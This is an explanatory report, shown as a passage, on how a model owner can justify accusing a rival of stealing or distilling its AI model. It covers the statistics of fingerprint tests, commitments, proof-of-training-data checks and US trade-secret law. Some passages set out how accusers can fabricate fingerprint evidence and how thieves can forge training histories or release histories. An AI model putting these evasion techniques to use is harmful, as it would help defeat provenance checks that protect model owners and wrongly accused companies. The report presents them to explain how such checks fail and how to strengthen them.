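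K3 does not fit this pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* links to reports on K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6, so customers could watch the series develop. K3 still improved sharply on K2.6. Its rating on one set of office tasks was 1,668, compared with 1,190 for K2.6. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3 would win about 94 per cent of comparisons. But the improvement was uneven. The Decoder reports that K3 came first in about seven of Moonshot's own 35 tests, and that its hallucination rate in independent tests rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

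A company may also have innocent reasons for showing no earlier models. It may have kept them private or licensed its model from someone else. A new company has no earlier models to show, but its chip rentals, electricity use and recruitment could still reveal a long development effort. A thief could create a false history by first releasing weakened versions of the stolen model, although each release would give the owner another model to test.

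## From a technical match to a justified accusation

Every test described so far can give a wrong result, and a falsely accused company can lose customers, investors or access to chips. Before making an accusation, an owner needs to know how often a positive result would be wrong among the models it tests, which depends on more than the test's accuracy.

### What a positive result is worth

Take an invented test that detects 85 per cent of copies and falsely flags 1 per cent of other models, much like the better output tests on small models. Suppose that one suspect in 200 is really a copy. Among 20,000 such suspects, the results would be:

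| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Other models | 199 | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| All suspects | 284 | 19,716 | 20,000 |

Only 85 of the 284 flagged models are copies, so a flagged model has about a 30 per cent chance of being a copy and a 70 per cent chance of being innocent. The second figure is easy to confuse with the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an innocent model is flagged.

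The same reasoning applies when an owner tests one suspect rather than 20,000 rivals. The odds of copying start at 1 to 199, and a positive result multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.85/0.01 = 85, to give 85 to 199, or a probability of about 30 per cent. If records of a break-in had already raised the probability to one in five, the same result would raise it to about 96 per cent. An owner can therefore strengthen its case a great deal with evidence unrelated to the models' behaviour, such as the fact that a contractor worked for both companies. But if it suspected the rival only because the two models seemed alike, it can't use that likeness both to set the starting odds and as a test result.

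An owner that searches the whole market will also find matches by luck. If it tests 199 innocent models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86 per cent.

The false-alarm rate may be too low for suspects that were distilled from answers from the owner's model. Suppose a tenth of the innocent models in the table were distilled this way, and the test flags 30 per cent of those. It would then flag about 776 innocent models in total instead of 199, and a flagged model would have only a 10 per cent chance of being a copy.

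How sure the owner should be depends on the consequences. If p is the probability of copying, B the benefit of a correct accusation and C the cost of a false one, accusing makes sense only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the owner should wait to accuse until p, the probability of theft, exceeds 90 per cent. At 30 per cent, it could reasonably search its security logs again or ask the rival privately for an explanation, since either would do little harm to an innocent company.

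### Adding a second test

A second test of the same accuracy can settle the matter if its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 72 of the 85 copies that the first test found and only two of the 199 innocent models, which raises the probability of copying to 97 per cent. But the two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only under that condition. The general rule for results E₁ and E₂ is

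P(E₁, E₂ | copy) / P(E₁, E₂ | innocent) = [P(E₁ | copy) / P(E₁ | innocent)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, copy) / P(E₂ | E₁, innocent)].

The last term asks how often the second test flags innocent models that the first has already flagged:

| Share of those models that the second test flags | Copies flagged twice | Innocent models flagged twice | Chance that a model flagged twice is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 72 | 2 | 97% |
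| 10% | 72 | 20 | 78% |
| 50% | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 100% (and the same copies) | 85 | 199 | 30% |

Evidence from comparing the models' answers to random prompts and counting their shared mistakes might belong near the bottom of this table, because distillation can increase both the similarity of the answers and the number of shared mistakes. Two comparisons of weights have the same problem if both companies built on the same open-weight model. A planted response and the record of an intrusion make a better pair, because both would implicate an innocent company only if two unrelated accidents had happened.

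It is difficult to measure whether two tests tend to give false alarms on the same models. If the first test has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an investigator would need about 10,000 unrelated models to find 100 that it wrongly flags, and far fewer independently trained frontier models exist. Any argument that the tests are independent therefore usually has to rest on an understanding of what each test responds to.

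### Dishonest and mistaken accusers

The calculations so far assume that the owner chose its test before seeing the result. *From Bits to Beliefs* explains how an owner could cheat by choosing afterwards. Its fingerprint consists of questions with two acceptable answers, one for 0 and one for 1, and the suspect's answers should spell out the owner's secret code. An unrelated model would match a fixed 20-digit code about one time in a million. But an owner that decides which answer stands for 1 after reading the replies can make any model match perfectly. A sincere owner can also overstate the evidence, to a lesser degree, by trying many tests and reporting only the one that worked.

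The owner can remedy this with a commitment, which it makes by putting its questions, its code and a random secret through a hash function and publishing the short result with a date. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, and the owner can't find different questions that produce the same hash. In a dispute, the owner reveals the originals, and a judge recalculates the hash and checks that the date is earlier than the suspect model's release. *RAFP* (2025) proposes a similar scheme with many fingerprints, so that the owner can reveal one and keep the others secret.

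Commitments also help against a thief who accuses the owner. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can extract an intrinsic fingerprint from them and claim to own the model. A dated hash of the owner's weights would show that the owner had them first.

But a commitment is not enough by itself. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can prepare false evidence before the suspect model exists. An honest owner chooses test inputs on which only its own model and copies of it give a certain answer. A dishonest accuser finds inputs on which nearly every model of that kind makes the same mistake, commits to them and waits for a competitor to appear.

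The researchers tried this with image-recognition models. They altered photographs slightly until their own model misclassified them, and trained a few extra models to find alterations that fooled all their models. They then tested false ownership claims against six published schemes for proving ownership. When the threshold for a match was the average score of known copies and known independent models, the false claims succeeded against all six. When the threshold was stricter, set at the lowest score of any known copy, the claims failed against only one scheme.

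One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service whose design and training data the researchers did not know. It gave the wrong answer they had predicted for about 68 per cent of the altered photographs, above the strictest threshold in any of the schemes, which was 59 per cent. Once the extra models were ready, preparing the photographs took about ten minutes.

*FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three fingerprinting methods that made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did. Liu and colleagues tested image models, and their accuser had data similar to the suspect's training data. It is uncertain whether the attack would work as well on frontier language models, but the previous sections gave many examples of mistakes that unrelated language models share.

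Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's test on them. If the test flags those too, the judge should reject the claim. This works only with a dated commitment, because an accuser who could study the suspect first would choose inputs that fool that model and no other. The judge could also prevent this by creating the test inputs. For an intrinsic fingerprint, the owner then needs to commit only to its model's weights, and the judge can create the inputs and run the test if a dispute arises. In a dispute over a frontier model, the judge could hardly afford to train comparable models and would have to borrow existing ones.

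### How an innocent company can clear itself

A company that trained its own model should have records that a thief lacks, including the training text, the training code, the chip logs and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). But a thief can forge records of a training run that ends in the stolen weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes "proof of training data", a general approach an examiner could use to check such a history. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and the examiner applies several tests.

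One concerns the seed. The developer must calculate it from the training data as

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data, ∘ joins strings end to end and r is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines both the initialization and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data would change both completely, so a forger can't pick convenient starting values or arrange the data to steer training towards the stolen weights.

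Another test relies on the fact that a model predicts text especially well just after training on it, and less well later. The examiner samples text from each stretch of training and checks whether the model's predictions of that text improve most at the first checkpoint after that stretch.

The examiner can also repeat a stretch of training from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ and compare the result, Ŵᵢ, with the checkpoint that the developer reported:

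error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

Small differences between chips prevent a perfect match, but the distance between the two results should be small compared with how far the weights moved.

A thief could train a model honestly for a while and then continue the training record with checkpoints from someone else's run. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2, a small language model. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and a memorization test found no trace of the earlier text in the later checkpoints. When they disguised a jump by inserting averages of the checkpoints on either side, the averages also failed the test.

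Looking for such jumps matters because random checks could easily miss a single join. An examiner who repeated 20 of 1,000 stretches would have only a 2 per cent chance of including the false stretch. The seed and memory tests take about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, and repeating stretches adds to that.

The method is promising but far from ready to settle a dispute between frontier laboratories. The largest model in the main experiments had 1 billion parameters, and Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests are provably secure. The seed test doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training. An accused company also can't adopt the seed rule after training its model, although an examiner could still repeat parts of the original training run.

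A valid training history would clear the company of copying weights, but not necessarily of distillation. Small amounts of undeclared data can escape the tests, and the declared data might include purchased transcripts under an innocent label. A thief who trained a student model on a stolen model's answers would have a genuine training history for the student. The examiner would have to find out where the text came from as well as whether the company trained on it.

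### Neutral inspection

If both companies cooperate, comparing the weights is much simpler than checking a whole training history. They could agree in advance on the tests, thresholds and control models, and each give a neutral examiner a hash of its weights. They would then load the weights onto isolated machines, where the examiner would check them against the hashes, run the tests and report only the agreed results. The examiner would also have to confirm that the rival's public service runs the same weights the rival submitted.

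An innocent company may still refuse. Its weights and training methods are probably its most valuable secrets, and an examiner could leak them. Its training data might reveal unlicensed books, customers' conversations or distillation from a third company. It may have lost some of its records, and cooperating once could encourage other rivals to accuse it too. Companies have resisted much milder disclosure. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) describes xAI's unsuccessful attempt to get an injunction against a California law that requires developers to publish documentation about their training data.

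A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. If 90 per cent of thieves and 60 per cent of innocent companies would refuse (invented figures), a refusal would raise the 30 per cent probability in the earlier example only to about 39 per cent. A refusal would be more informative if the offer included strong protections for the rival's secrets, because an innocent company would then have fewer reasons to refuse.

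The owner faces a similar dilemma. To let others check a weight comparison, it has to show its own weights to somebody. Revealing a planted prompt lets the rival block it, and describing how the owner detected an intrusion could help the next intruder. If the best evidence came from an informant, publishing it might endanger that person. An early accusation also gives the rival time to alter its model or destroy records, so it makes sense for the owner to save the suspect model's answers, download any published weights and record their hashes before making any accusation.

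### What American law requires

An American civil court normally asks whether a claim is more probable than not, so a 30 per cent chance of copying would fail even this fairly low standard. The owner must also prove that the model was a trade secret and that it was misappropriated. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret from someone who obtained it by "improper means", if the recipient knew or had reason to know this. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

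A close match between the weights meets only some of these requirements:

| What the owner has to show | What the match contributes | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights were a valuable secret | Nothing | Records of its security and of everyone with access |
| The rival had them | Strong evidence, unless both models share a base | Proof that the tested weights belong to the rival's product |
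| Someone obtained them improperly | Evidence against independent derivation | Signs of an intrusion, or a witness |
| The rival knew or should have known | Little, though deliberate scrambling would suggest it | Messages, payments or testimony |

Proof that the rival broke in itself would also show that it knew the weights were stolen. If it instead bought them from a contractor who claimed to own them, the case could depend on whether it knew they were stolen. Trade secret law would hardly have helped the makers of Qwen and MiniCPM, because they had published their weights. They would have had to rely on licences or copyright.

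Prosecutors also need to know how the secret left the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136. Defenses* advises them to establish how the secret was misappropriated, so that a defendant can't successfully claim to have discovered it by reverse engineering. It adds that showing someone could have discovered the secret that way is no defence. By the same reasoning, a company that took a model's weights could not excuse itself by showing that distillation would have produced an equally good model.

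A lawsuit over a theft can depend heavily on the link between the theft and the company that benefits. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She concluded that xAI had sued the wrong party even if the employees' alleged thefts were significant, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

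xAI tried again, and in June Lin dismissed the case for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Asking a new employee about past work did not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

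Stolen weights might be easier to trace than the information in that case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains how hard it is for a plaintiff to connect a stolen file to a particular ability of a finished model. A training recipe leaves no obvious mark on the resulting model, but weights can remain recognizable after months of further training. A match could therefore provide the evidence of use that plaintiffs in such cases often lack, though a plaintiff would still have to show what the rival knew.

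### Distillation and copyright

The law on distillation is less settled. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, sets out both sides in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Querying a public service to learn how it behaves resembles buying a product and taking it apart, which is legal. But customers usually agree not to use the answers to build competing models, and Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking that agreement makes the extraction improper. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that it does, because the legal allowance for reverse engineering covers people who own a product outright, and customers of a model service have only conditional access.

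The closest precedent that Tishler discusses is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision. The defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that collecting public information on that scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's owner could compare this with millions of automated requests to its model. A rival could reply that the quotes came from an existing database, whereas a model writes each answer on request. It could add that it must still train its own model on the answers.

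The rival might also say that it used the answers only to check its own model's answers. Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Request logs could look much the same whether the rival used the answers for training or only for checking, so the owner would probably need the rival's internal records to tell which it did.

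Copyright is an uncertain alternative for the owner. American copyright protects works by human authors, but an automated process sets a model's weights. It is not settled whether the people who designed that process did enough to count as authors. Mondaq cites the limits of copyright and patent protection as one reason trade-secret law has become more important for AI.

### Accusations by governments

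A government can act on information that it never shows to the accused. In April 2026 the White House stated in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that the government had information indicating foreign distillation of American models (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The White House used similar wording when it accused Moonshot in July. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would consider imposing sanctions on foreign companies that stole intellectual property and adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

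Congress has considered making such penalties more systematic. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation attacks and authorize sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. Senators from both parties introduced a related bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

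Secret intelligence can be better evidence than any technical test, because an intercepted message about moving the weights could reveal who took them and who knew, which a fingerprint can't show. But outsiders who hear only the government's conclusion can't test it as a defendant normally could in court, by seeing the evidence, questioning witnesses and hiring experts who might find an innocent explanation. They have to judge it by the agency's past accuracy and any details they can check. The government could make its accusations easier to assess by publishing the technical part of its evidence, or letting an independent examiner with a security clearance report on the rest.

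Outsiders should also check whether the government's information is independent of the company's. If an agency relied mainly on Anthropic's account records, its accusation and Anthropic's would count as one piece of evidence, however many officials repeated it. Repeated press reports call for the same caution. In October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train their latest models, and other outlets repeated the claim. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the reports relied largely on anonymous sources, and nobody had published logs or training data showing that the alleged campaigns took place.
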